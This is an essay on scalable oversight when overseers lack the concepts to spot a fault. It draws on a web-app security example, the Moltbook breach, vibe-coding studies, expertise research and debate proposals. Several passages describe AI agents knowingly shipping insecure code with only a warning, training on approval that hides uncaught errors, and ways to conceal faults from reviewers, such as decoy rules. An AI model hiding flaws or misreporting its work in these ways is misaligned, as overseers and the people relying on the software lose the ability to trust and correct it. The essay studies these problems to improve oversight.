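# Overseeing an AI when the overseer lacks the concepts to know where to look

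## What does an overseer lack when it lacks the concepts?

Overseeing an AI system means deciding whether what it produces is good enough to use. The overseer can be a person or another system, for instance an engineer who reads code before it goes live, or a customer who ordered the software and cannot read code. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes how oversight gets harder. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can still judge them on sight. Some answers contain a flaw too subtle for a person to detect. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that are more knowledgeable or capable than they are.

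An overseer can miss a flaw because it lacks skill, information or concepts, and each gap has a different remedy. With a skill gap, the overseer knows what to check but can't carry out the check. Training, a tool or an hour of a specialist's time can close that gap. With an information gap, the overseer could judge the evidence but nobody provides it, so the overseer needs access. With a concept gap, the overseer lacks the idea needed to see that a certain fault is possible, and so never looks for that fault. Nothing the overseer would think to request closes this gap, so someone else has to introduce the idea or set up a check that catches the fault whether or not the overseer has heard of it.

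### One application, three gaps

Suppose a woman who runs a small physiotherapy practice and has never programmed asks an AI to build a web application where patients log in and read their treatment notes. She tries it with a test account, and it works as she expects. The correct password brings up the test patient's notes, and a wrong password gives an error.

The application keeps the notes in a database table, one row per note. The login establishes who a user is, but no rule limits which rows that user may read. The pages she clicks through request only the rows of whoever has logged in, so each patient sees only their own notes on screen. But a patient who sends a request straight to the database, which takes a little know-how and a few minutes, gets back every row in the table.

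Suppose she has a skill gap. A friend has told her that such applications need a rule about rows, but she doesn't know how to test whether hers has one. She knows what question to ask, so she can take it to a freelancer or another AI and hold off publishing until she has an answer.

She might instead have the skill but lack access to the code. She would recognise a row rule if she saw one, but the company that hosts the application keeps the database settings private. This is an information gap, and she knows exactly what to ask for. If the company refuses, she can treat the refusal as a warning and keep patient notes off the site.

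With a concept gap, she does none of this. She has never heard of rules on rows and thinks a login is all there is to security, so she publishes. Access to the code would help little, because the fault is a missing line and nothing in the several thousand lines she can see would look wrong to her. If she had an hour with a security engineer, she might spend it asking whether the passwords should be longer. A good engineer would bring up the missing rules unasked, but then the engineer would have supplied the concept. She is also likely to be more confident than she would be with either of the other gaps, because she isn't aware of any open question.

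Psychologists call her condition hypocognition, which means having no word or mental representation for some object, category or idea. The anthropologist Robert Levy introduced the term to modern behavioural science. Kaidi Wu and David Dunning reviewed the research in *Hypocognition* (2018) and concluded that people can't be expected to notice their own hypocognition. In Scientific American's *Unknown Unknowns*, they give the example of type 2 diabetes. By their estimate, a third of people with the disease notice blurry vision, dry mouth and frequent urination but don't seek treatment, because they lack the concept that would connect these symptoms and alert them to a problem. That third probably includes both people who have never heard of diabetes and people who have heard of it but never connected it with themselves. Only the first group has a concept gap in the strict sense.

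Software engineers also often have a concept but fail to use it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which drew on interviews with engineers who use AI coding assistants, found that those who could describe good authorization practice (the rules on who may do what) still left security out of their first requests to the AI and thought of it as something to catch later, in review. A one-word reminder might be enough for such an engineer, but the practice owner would not know what the word meant.

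### Moltbook, and how common the fault is

A case very close to the constructed one occurred in January 2026. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had gone viral, and its founder had announced that AI wrote all of its code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* recounts how the security company's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Supabase, the database service behind the site, is designed for this key to be public and relies on row-level rules to limit what its holder can do. Moltbook had no such rules, and Fortune (2026) reported that an intruder did not need to log in. Anyone with the key could read and alter the platform's data, including 1.5 million access tokens for agents, about 35,000 email addresses and some 4,000 private messages.

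Wiz contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January. Moltbook made its first repair less than two hours later, securing three tables. Wiz then discovered that strangers could still edit posts, and after Moltbook fixed that, Wiz found more exposed tables, including one with 29,000 email addresses. The fourth and last repair came about ninety minutes after the first. Moltbook already knew about the general problem, but outsiders still had to point out further vulnerabilities twice.

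Wiz does not say whether the founder had heard of row-level rules. The case therefore shows that a product can have this fault while thousands of people use it happily, but it doesn't show which gap let the fault through. There is also no sign that anybody hid anything. Wiz traces the problem to a single configuration setting.

Access control faults, such as the missing row rule, appeared in 64% of the web applications examined in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). ("Vibe coding" means describing what one wants and leaving the code to the AI.) The study used a random sample of 200 live applications that AI agents had written almost entirely. AI auditors searched each application for vulnerabilities, and two reviewers with security expertise confirmed the ones that an attacker could exploit. Of all 1,186 vulnerabilities, 55.5% broke what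 Deng and colleagues call hidden security rules, which are requirements that safe software must meet but that the user's request never mentions. Breaking one often has no visible effect on how the application works. The sample consists of open-source projects showing traces of two popular tools, so the exact shares may not carry over to other software.

Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) gives a looser count. The security firm Red Access told Axios that it had found 380,000 publicly reachable items built with such tools, about 5,000 of them holding sensitive company data. Some of that exposure has a different cause, since certain tools made new applications public by default.

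Deng and colleagues also ran an experiment relevant to owners who lack the concept. They reconstructed the situations in which 70 of the vulnerabilities had arisen, gave an AI agent the same task three times under each of eight configurations, and counted how often the vulnerability came back. With a short non-expert request, hidden-rule vulnerabilities came back in 16 of 66 runs. Adding "review your changes" left the count at 16, while adding "ready for production" lowered it to 4. A longer request with technical instructions raised it to 24, apparently because the agent followed the request more literally.

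It is mildly encouraging that anybody can type "ready for production" without knowing what a row rule is. But "review your changes" sounds just as sensible, and a layperson can't tell in advance which phrase will help. The test also included only 22 vulnerabilities of this kind.

### Accidents and concealed failures

Moltbook's missing rules look like an accident. An overseer that lacks the relevant concepts is much worse off when a failure is concealed, meaning that the work's maker knows of the fault or has been rewarded for keeping it out of sight.

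Suppose an application can have ten kinds of fault and the overseer checks for eight. If a fault introduced by accident is equally likely to be of any kind, she catches it four times in five. But a maker who wants the fault to survive, and who can guess what she checks, will pick one of the two kinds she has never heard of, and she will miss it however carefully she checks for the other eight.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary training can produce the same result without a scheming maker. The paper is about using AI agents for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. When developers train an AI on human approval, only the errors that a reviewer catches count against it. Suppose its work starts with a hundred errors, fifty of them of a kind the reviewer recognises, and training removes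 those fifty. The work is now better, but the reviewer, who used to catch half of the errors, catches none of those that remain, so the work appears to have no errors.

Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes no person would make, which reviewers would not think to check for. In their example, a research agent writes a test for whether a model is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and gives the file a name that reveals the test to the model. This is easy to fix once somebody thinks of it. They also expect that some future safety arguments may rest on concepts alien to human ones, where there is no such easy fix. The paper argues for these claims but reports no experiment of its own. Bowkis and colleagues grant that in most fields later work or experience reveals what reviewers missed, much as strangers found the hole in Moltbook. They worry that with advanced AI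 systems, the first failure could be too harmful to learn from.

Some failures fall between accident and concealment. In the replay experiment, the security holes reappeared in 434 runs across all configurations. Deng and colleagues found that in 90 of these runs the agent had explicitly acknowledged the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a comment or a warning instead of a fix. This is hardly concealment, but a comment in the code doesn't help an owner who doesn't read code, and a warning that does reach her is about something she has never heard of.

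### Debate, consultancy and critics

Several proposals for scalable oversight use another AI to try to give the overseer the knowledge it lacks. In experiments, the overseer is often a person or weaker model that must judge which answer is right without knowing the field.

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate, base their hopes for it on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so each side has both a motive and the means to expose what the other leaves out. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Consultancy is the usual baseline for debate because it shows how the judge does when no one argues the other side. A critic is an AI that examines another AI's answer and reports faults to the judge. Irving and colleagues also suggested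 critics, but noted that a reported flaw may be too hard for the judge to assess.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates debate with a choice of holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and Bali is ahead because it is warmer until the first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The judge had not thought of that but knows what a passport is, so one sentence is enough. In the physiotherapy practice, one debater would say that the table has no row-level rule, the other would reply that the login takes care of it, and the owner would have to choose between two statements about something she first heard of half a minute ago. Reminding a judge of something they already know is much easier than teaching them a new concept while an opponent disputes it, and the passport example is evidence only that debate can do the easier task.

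### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI systems now produce work that hardly anyone can assess by reading it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets software check each step of a mathematical argument. No readable paper came with it, and *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) describes mathematicians scrambling to understand the code. On the same day the evaluation group METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

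Nobody has to take the proof on trust, though. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certifying it took one day. Dozens of people compiled the code, several independent programs checked the steps, and two tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. People can use these programs without understanding why the proof works, but they need that statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. For the physiotherapy practice, the corresponding statement would be that no patient can read another patient's rows. Software could test this in seconds, but somebody has to write the statement first, and the owner doesn't know that one is needed.

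## What do experts notice that novices miss?

The owner of the physiotherapy practice could read every line of her application and see nothing wrong. A security engineer who opened the same files would probably look for the row rule within minutes. Psychologists have studied this kind of difference for decades, mostly by giving experts and beginners the same material and recording how each group interprets it.

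### Sorting physics problems

The best-known of these studies is *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981). Eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics sorted 24 mechanics problems by how they would solve them. They had no pencil or paper, so they could not work out the answers first.

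The experts and novices sorted the problems into very different piles. Novices mostly named their categories after objects and terms from the text, such as springs or inclined planes, while experts mostly named theirs after laws of physics. Of 20 distinct categories, the groups had only five in common. They made about the same number of piles, 8.4 on average for experts and 8.6 for novices, and both groups nearly reproduced their first attempt when they sorted the cards again. The experts took longer the first time, about 45 seconds per problem against 30 for the novices.

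Seven of the eight novices paired a problem about a block on a ramp with another ramp problem, and one of them explained that both had "blocks on inclined planes with angles". Six of the eight experts paired the first problem with one about a spring. The ramp and the spring look nothing alike, but one can solve both problems with conservation of energy, the law that energy can change form while the total stays the same. Someone who thinks of that law can compare the start with the end and ignore the motion in between.

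Psychologists distinguish a problem's surface features (the objects and words in it) from its deep structure (the principle that solves it). Chi and VanLehn (2012) point out in *Seeing Deep Structure From the Interactions of Surface Features* that people can usually perceive surface features directly, but often not deep structure.

In a separate test, Chi and colleagues asked eight novices and eight graduate students to circle the words that helped them judge how difficult a problem was. The graduate students tended to circle fewer words, and the novices had circled almost all of those too, so the novices weren't skipping the relevant text. Highlighting the relevant line for a lay overseer may therefore not help much, since she may already have read it and thought it mattered.

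The novices had also met the laws before. When one of them had three minutes to say everything he knew about inclined planes, he listed the angle, the mass and height of the block, and the coefficients of friction. He mentioned conservation of energy only at the end, and not as a way of solving anything. An expert given the same three minutes began with Newton's laws and conservation of energy, and said when each applies. The novices had met conservation of energy in a course but didn't think of it when they saw a ramp, so they did not have a concept gap in the strict sense. The practice owner, who has never met the idea of a row rule, is worse off than the novices.

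### How well the sorting result holds up

By 2012, more than 3,000 publications had cited the 1981 study. But Wolf (2012) reports in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, based on an informal survey of researchers, that most attempts by physicists to repeat it fail and that the failures go unpublished. The study can no longer be repeated exactly, because most of the original problems and the details of the analysis are lost.

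Mason and Singh (2016), in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, came fairly close. They identified seven of the original problems from a textbook, wrote or adapted others, and had 403 students in three introductory classes sort 25 problems each. One class received the seven originals. The table compares how many people used some of the categories, with figures from their *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* (2016). A dash means that at most one person in the group used the category, because the 1981 lists omitted categories used by only one person.

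| Category | 1981 novices | 1981 experts | Course without calculus, seven original problems (109 students) | Course with calculus, new problems (180 students) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined planes | 4 of 8 | – | 19% | 18% |
| Pulleys | 3 of 8 | – | 16% | 2% |
| Newton's laws | – | 6 of 8 | 18% | 38% |
| Energy principles | – | 6 of 8 | 31% | 73% |

Many ordinary students, then, used categories that had seemed exclusive to experts. Mason and Singh also tested 21 graduate students and seven professors. The graduate students, who would have counted as experts in 1981, overlapped heavily with the undergraduates in the calculus course. The professors did much better than the graduate students.

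Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012) raised a more basic challenge in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*. They had 18 professors and 23 novices sort 50 problems, and calculated how much each person's piles differed from everyone else's. Most of the variation was unrelated to knowledge of physics, and expertise was only the second-largest source. The largest was the difference between "stackers", who made a few large piles, and "spreaders", who made many small ones. Both types appeared among professors and novices.

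Wolf then asked how much the choice of problems matters. He took the same sorting data and recalculated the difference between professors and novices for 40,000 random sets of five problems and 275,000 random sets of ten. With some sets the two groups were almost indistinguishable, and with others they separated almost completely. The sets that worked best drew on many chapters of the textbook, required different kinds of steps, and contained easy problems. His explanation for the last point is that if a problem is hard enough, the expert can't tell what it is about either and sorts it more or less at random. (Nobody actually sorted these smaller sets on their own, so a real test might come out differently.)

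Wolf describes an earlier replication by Veldhuis that suggests the same thing. Ordinary textbook problems gave no clear result. Veldhuis then built problem sets that crossed laws with objects. In one set, for example, a ramp problem might need any of four laws. Professors sorted the problems in these sets by law, as in the 1981 study, while students did something more complicated than sorting by object.

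A weaker version of the 1981 result holds up. People who know a field well can group problems by principle even when the problems look unrelated, and professors do this better than students. The claim that beginners see only the surface is much less certain. The finding about easy problems is also bad news for expert review of advanced AI work. If it carries over, specialists' advantage over laypeople is largest on work the specialists find easy and shrinks as the work approaches the limit of what they can follow.

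### Chess boards and chunks

Experiments with chess players help explain the expert's advantage. Chi, Glaser and Rees (1981), in *Expertise in Problem Solving*, report that the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters considered no more moves than novices and looked no further ahead. But when he showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to recall it, the masters remembered far more. According to Wolf, when a position has about 25 pieces, an expert typically replaces about 90% of them correctly, and a novice 20 to 25%.

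William Chase and Herbert Simon tried the same test with the pieces scattered at random. Masters did as poorly as novices, so their advantage can't have come from better general memory. Chase and Simon also timed players rebuilding real positions. The players placed the pieces in quick bursts separated by pauses, and Chase and Simon treated each burst as one unit of memory, or chunk. A master's chunks held three to six pieces, often a familiar pattern such as a castled king or a chain of pawns, while a novice's held one. Masters and novices recalled about the same number of chunks. With five chunks each, a novice would place five of 25 pieces, or 20%, and a master with four or five pieces per chunk would place 20 to 25, which is close to Wolf's figures.

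Skilled electronics technicians who redraw a circuit diagram from memory do it one functional unit at a time, such as an amplifier or a filter, whereas beginners tend to reproduce groups of components that sit next to each other.

The results with scrambled boards suggest that what an expert notices depends on the material following the usual patterns of the field, which is a reason for caution about relying on experts as overseers. Bowkis and colleagues expect that some future safety arguments may rest on concepts alien to humans. A specialist reading such an argument might be in the position of a master looking at a scrambled board, though none of these experiments tested anything like this.

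### Noticing what is missing

Familiar patterns also create expectations, which let people notice when something is absent. Chi and colleagues recorded a physicist thinking aloud about a block that falls onto a spring. She thought of conservation of energy as soon as she read that the block was dropped. Because of that idea, she knew to check things such as whether the problem had a definite start and finish and whether friction removed any energy. The problem had both end points and no friction, so she kept the idea.

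A novice worked on the same problem. The falling block reminded him that its weight is Mg (mass times the acceleration due to gravity), and the spring reminded him that a spring of stiffness k compressed by x pushes back with a force kx. Both were forces, so he set them equal. Each formula is correct, and the result, x = Mg/k, looks tidy. But that is the compression at which the block would eventually come to rest, and the problem is to find the maximum compression. Conservation of energy gives that maximum, d, through the equation Mg(X + d) = ½kd². Even if the block starts just touching the spring (X = 0), d is 2Mg/k, twice the novice's answer.

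A physicist checking the novice's work would expect the height of the fall to appear in the answer and would see that it doesn't. Someone without that expectation could check both formulas, find them correct, and approve the result.

Chi and colleagues also asked two physicists and two students which features of 20 problems had led them to their approach. One physicist cited the absence of outside forces for four problems and the absence of friction for three. In a problem where two wheels suddenly lock together, he seems to have inferred that no outside force acted because the text mentioned nothing besides the wheels. The students cited things that were present, such as friction, gravity, pulleys and ramps. The evidence is thin because it comes from four people and the second physicist cited each absence only once, but it fits the example of the missing row rule well. An engineer who sees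 patient notes in a database expects a rule on who may read which rows, so she can notice that there isn't one, while the practice owner expects a login and sees nothing missing once he finds it.

### Radiologists and the gorilla

Radiology research has measured more directly how expertise affects attention. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* reports an experiment in which radiologists and untrained people briefly saw a chest X-ray before an unrelated task of detecting something on a screen. If the X-ray had a nodule (a small abnormal growth) on one side, the radiologists' attention shifted to that side, but the untrained people's did not. When the X-ray was upside down, the radiologists' attention shifted to the opposite side, which is harder to explain.

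But experts attend to what they have learned to look for. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew and colleagues had 24 radiologists search lung scans for nodules, and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not see it, and *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that twelve of those twenty had looked straight at it. All 25 untrained people who took the same test also missed it, according to *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of such studies by Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024). The radiologists were better at finding nodules, but since only four of them saw the gorilla, it is hard to say whether expertise helped them notice it.

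Radiologists miss real problems as well as gorillas, which one might argue are harmless to ignore because no patient has ever had one in the lung. They miss these problems even though they train to report more than the one they are searching for and, as *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out, know what the others look like. Hults and colleagues describe a study in which 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass. Thirty-three of them failed to report the mass, and years of experience made no difference. The mass lay outside the chest wall, where nobody would look for a lung nodule.

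Those 33 presumably all knew what a breast mass was, and a prompt can help people a lot when they already know what they are looking for. The same review cites brain specialists who routinely read MRI scans of 60 patients with known lesions and missed the lesions in 21 of them (35%). Two radiologists told to look for that particular kind of lesion missed them in an average of 4.5 patients (about 8%). The instruction worked because the radiologists already knew how to recognise such a lesion, just as a one-word reminder might be enough for an engineer who has put off thinking about security.

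Hults and colleagues review studies that give little support to one possibility they raise, that novices might look in places experts skip because they are less sure what is normal. When researchers hid a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray and showed it to 699 anaesthesiologists and trainees, only 34 reported it, and experience made little difference. Experience did help in a simulated traffic stop, where about 58% of police trainees missed a gun in plain view on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. Police officers have good reason to watch for guns. Hults and colleagues caution that many of the medical studies used several unexpected objects or left unclear what counted as noticing, so the exact rates are uncertain.

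### Skilled outsiders with a search engine

A science test called GPQA gives some idea of how far web search can help an overseer who lacks a concept. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and tried to make them impossible to answer by searching. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside a question's field got 34% right after spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. People who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions that the specialists later identified as flawed.

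Random guessing would score 25%, so the outsiders' 34% is only nine points better than chance. If people guess whenever they don't know the answer, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers, while the specialists, who scored 65%, knew about 53%.

The difference would be smaller on ordinary questions, since the writers chose these to be hard for outsiders. The scores also mix skill gaps with concept gaps, because an outsider may fail either because she can't do a calculation or because she has never heard of the effect that decides the answer. But the test understates the difficulty outsiders would face in one respect, since it gives them a question and four possible answers, while the practice owner would have to come up with the question herself.

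When GPQA came out, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% on a selection of its hardest questions. AI systems have since outscored both the outsiders and the specialists. They can also do the sorting task. In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, Kortemeyer (2025) gave GPT-5 Thinking 60 problems from his own final exams, and it grouped them by method of solution. On questions like these, a specialist overseeing an AI is now less likely than the AI to answer correctly, and a layperson is even less likely to.

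### Faults that someone has hidden

Almost nobody in these studies was trying to fool the participants. Drew and colleagues made their gorilla very large. The GPQA question writers made their questions hard, but no one tried to persuade the outsiders of a wrong answer.

The 1981 sorting study by Chi and colleagues included two problems that mention energy but are solved mainly by conservation of momentum. A student whose sorting they published put both under conservation of energy. A professor classified both correctly, but he had already spent a long time thinking about how to solve them. The other physicist first chose energy for one of the two and then changed her mind. A little misleading wording was enough to mislead the student and may have briefly misled a physicist, but three people are too few to show how often this happens.

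Someone who wanted to hide a fault from an expert could do much better by putting it where the expert has no reason to look, like the breast mass outside the chest wall, or by supplying a decoy that looks like what the expert expects to find. In the physiotherapy application, the decoy might be a row rule whose condition is always true, which lets every patient read every row. An engineer who checks only that a rule exists would miss the fault. To find it, she would have to read the condition, or log in as one patient and request another's notes. None of these experiments measured how often experts would fall for such a decoy.

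## Can overseers find out which concepts they lack?

The practice owner doesn't see what a security engineer would, but she can ask questions, and one might happen to lead to the missing row rule. That depends on whether people ask about things they have never heard of.

### Questions about a text editor

At a 1970s research seminar on computer techniques, the beginners it was meant for asked few questions, while the more expert programmers asked many and came to dominate the discussion. Miyake and Norman (1978) tested this observation in an experiment, reported in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*.

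Sixty undergraduates who knew nothing about computers read a manual for a text editor. Half had first spent 25 to 50 minutes learning three commands of a related editor. Half of the trained students and half of the novices read an easy manual with plain language and concrete examples. The rest read a hard one that used technical language and opened with abstract concepts. They all said every question and thought aloud as they worked, and the experimenter never answered.

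With the easy manual, novices asked about an average of 15.1 different things, and trained students asked about 5.9. But with the hard manual, novices asked about 12.5 things and trained students asked about 15.3. The trained students presumably asked little about the easy manual because they understood it. Miyake and Norman think the novices asked less about the hard manual because they had no framework for forming questions.

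Norman later wrote that anyone who has read the paper's title, which continues "to know what is not known", doesn't need to read the paper. But the results are less clear-cut than the title suggests. The difference between 12.5 and 15.3 is small compared with the spread between individuals, and is statistically significant only after adjusting for how talkative each student was. The hard and easy manuals also differed in order of presentation, not just difficulty.

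These novices raised a dozen things each and turned back to earlier cards about twice as often as novices with the easy manual, which suggests that they were trying. But a count of questions doesn't show whether the answers would have helped. One student asked whether NED, the editor's name, was a person. The practice owner might likewise ask her AI twenty sensible questions about passwords and backups and feel that she had been thorough, even if the answers didn't help her.

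### Symptoms that people leave out

An AI that knows about row rules could make up for her poor questions if she told it enough. The best evidence on how well this works comes from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios and asked them to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios and decided the right answers. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

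Given the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people who used the models. The two groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

Part of the loss occurred before the models answered. In conversation with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66 to 73% of the time. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

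Two other participants had a scenario about bleeding around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The chatbot told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present the pair mainly as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages, and chance may have played a part. Still, a doctor would ask whether the headache came on suddenly. The scenario text included the word "suddenly", but the participant who left it out seems not to have known that it mattered.

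The rest of the loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their answers, 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the right suggestion. Some participants had also narrowed the conversation by asking, for example, whether stress could be the cause.

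It is hard to say how much of this reflects missing concepts. The participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 each, so some may have written short messages because they were in a hurry. The models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions. Bean and colleagues argue that a medical chatbot would have to interview users as doctors do, because patients may not know which symptoms are important.

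The study also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge, a substitution that would make oversight methods easier to test. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. An AI told to play a layperson probably still uses expert knowledge to select which details to mention.

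### Errors that nobody complains about

An overseer who doesn't know what to ask beforehand might still notice afterwards that something has gone wrong. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for signs of this in 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. AI annotators marked 62,557 of them as containing a failure. In 79% of these the user gave no sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and 9% were mixed. In one common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call the confidence trap, the chatbot gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

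The 79% probably includes errors that users noticed but didn't report. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no occasion to complain. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures falls to 50%. The most frequent pattern was that the user left, perhaps after noticing the error and giving up. A company that counts complaints can't tell whether a silent user was satisfied, missed an error, or noticed one and gave up.

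Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old one-message requests. The newer models failed much less often, but most of their remaining failures were again invisible. That last result is weak evidence because the users wrote their only message years before the new answers existed, so they could not have objected to them.

### A blind spot in four cases

These studies show that people often fail to discover what they are missing. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues formally that in a certain sense they can't discover it, at least from their own observations. He describes an observer as a partition, which divides all possible cases into classes whose members the observer can't tell apart. If P(s) is what the observer perceives in case s, any verdict v must be computed from P(s), so v(s) = g(P(s)) for some rule g. This means that if P(s) = P(t), then v(s)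 = v(t), and the observer gives the same verdict on every case in a class.

Suppose a product is acceptable only if it encrypts its data and limits who can access that data. The overseer can perceive only whether the data is encrypted.

| Case | Encrypts data | Limits access | Right verdict | What the overseer perceives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | accept | encrypted |
| B | yes | no | reject | encrypted |
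| C | no | yes | reject | not encrypted |
| D | no | no | reject | not encrypted |

Her classes are {A, B} and {C, D}. She has to give A and B the same verdict, but the right verdicts differ, so she gets one of them wrong whatever rule she follows. If she accepts encrypted products and rejects the others, she is wrong about B. If she rejects everything, she is wrong about A. The two remaining rules both accept unencrypted products and get three of the four cases wrong. Choosing at random doesn't help either. If she accepts encrypted products with probability p, she is wrong about A with probability 1 − p and about B with probability p, so she still makes one error on average across the two.

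Her own observations can't reveal the problem. Suppose she inspects A on Monday and B on Tuesday. She writes "encrypted" on both days, exactly as she would if she had inspected A twice. Anything she infers from her notes, including whether she is missing something, would therefore be the same in both cases. Inspecting encryption more carefully only produces more copies of the same note. Mahran adds the qualification that being shown A and B together counts as a new case, and the partition doesn't settle what she would perceive in it.

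A colleague who perceives only access would sort the cases into {A, C} and {B, D}, so on his own he would misjudge either A or C. But each of the four cases produces a different pair of reports from him and the overseer. She reports "encrypted" and he reports "limited" only for A, so together they judge every case correctly if they accept only products that get both of these reports. Adding another encryption specialist instead, however good, would not help, because the specialist would also put A and B in the same class.

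This works even if the overseer never learns what an access limit is, as long as she respects her colleague's veto. But somebody has to have picked him because he looks at access. That is hard for teams of overseers in practice, because a person who has never heard of access limits doesn't know to recruit someone who checks them.

The model is more useful for stating the problem than for explaining it. An overseer who fully understood access limits but wasn't allowed to see the settings would have the same partition, so the model doesn't separate a concept gap from an information gap. It also needs some adjustment to fit the practice owner. Mahran counts every route from a case to an observer's output as perception, including plain copying. The owner could copy out the code of an application with a row rule and of one without, and the two copies would differ, so by this definition she tells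 them apart even though she can't see that the difference matters. The argument applies to her if each of her classes consists of applications she would describe in the same way.

Mahran's classes have sharp boundaries, whereas people can have a vague sense that something is off. Participants in the medical trial were on average more confident when they had chosen the right course of action, though this may just be because some scenarios were easier and felt easier. Mahran's model also leaves out what happens after a product goes into use. If product B leaks, patients complain, and the complaint is an observation that distinguishes B from A, though it may come too late for those patients.

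### What a seller's silence reveals

An overseer who can't observe access limits may be dealing with someone who knows all about them, and what that person or system leaves out could be a clue. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, a buyer can infer all the information a seller withholds.

Suppose the practice owner subscribes to ready-made software instead of having an AI build it. The software has weak, fair or strong access protection, and she thinks each is equally likely. She would sign up for 10 months if the protection is weak, 20 if fair and 30 if strong. When she is unsure, she chooses the average of the contract lengths for the levels she thinks possible. The company knows how good its protection is and wants the longest possible contract. It can prove the truth at no cost or say nothing, but it can't fake a proof.

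If every company said nothing, the owner would sign up for 20 months. A company with strong protection would therefore prove it and get 30. Once strong companies do this, the owner can infer that a silent company has weak or fair protection and would sign up for 15 months, so a company with fair protection is better off proving it and getting 20. Only weak companies then stay silent, and the owner correctly assumes the worst of them and signs up for 10 months.

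*Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) derives the same result for any number of quality levels, using rounds of reasoning much like these. The buyer and seller each consider what the other could sensibly do, and they rule out a possibility only when they have a reason to.

The result requires buyers to have what Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, call extreme scepticism towards everything the seller leaves out. They note that earlier research found buyers not sceptical enough. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, summarise experiments in which sellers often withheld bad news and buyers remained too optimistic about what they had not been told. Those buyers at least knew which attribute the seller was withholding information about.

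The reasoning fails completely if the owner has never heard of access protection. She then judges the software by what she knows about. Say this leads her to sign up for 20 months, as if the protection were fair.

| Access protection | Contract if the company proves it | Contract if silent, owner knows of access protection | Contract if silent, owner has never heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 months | 10 months | 20 months |
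| Fair | 20 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| Strong | 30 months | 10 months | 20 months |

A company with strong protection still gains by mentioning it. A company with weak protection now gets a contract twice as long by saying nothing. The owner draws no conclusion from its silence, because she isn't aware that there is anything to disclose.

Heifetz and colleagues prove this for a product with two attributes when the buyer is aware of only one. The buyer reasons perfectly and learns everything about that attribute, because she can infer bad news from the seller's silence about it. The seller tells her about the other attribute only when it makes the product look better. When he doesn't mention it, she can't be suspicious of his silence because she doesn't know the attribute exists.

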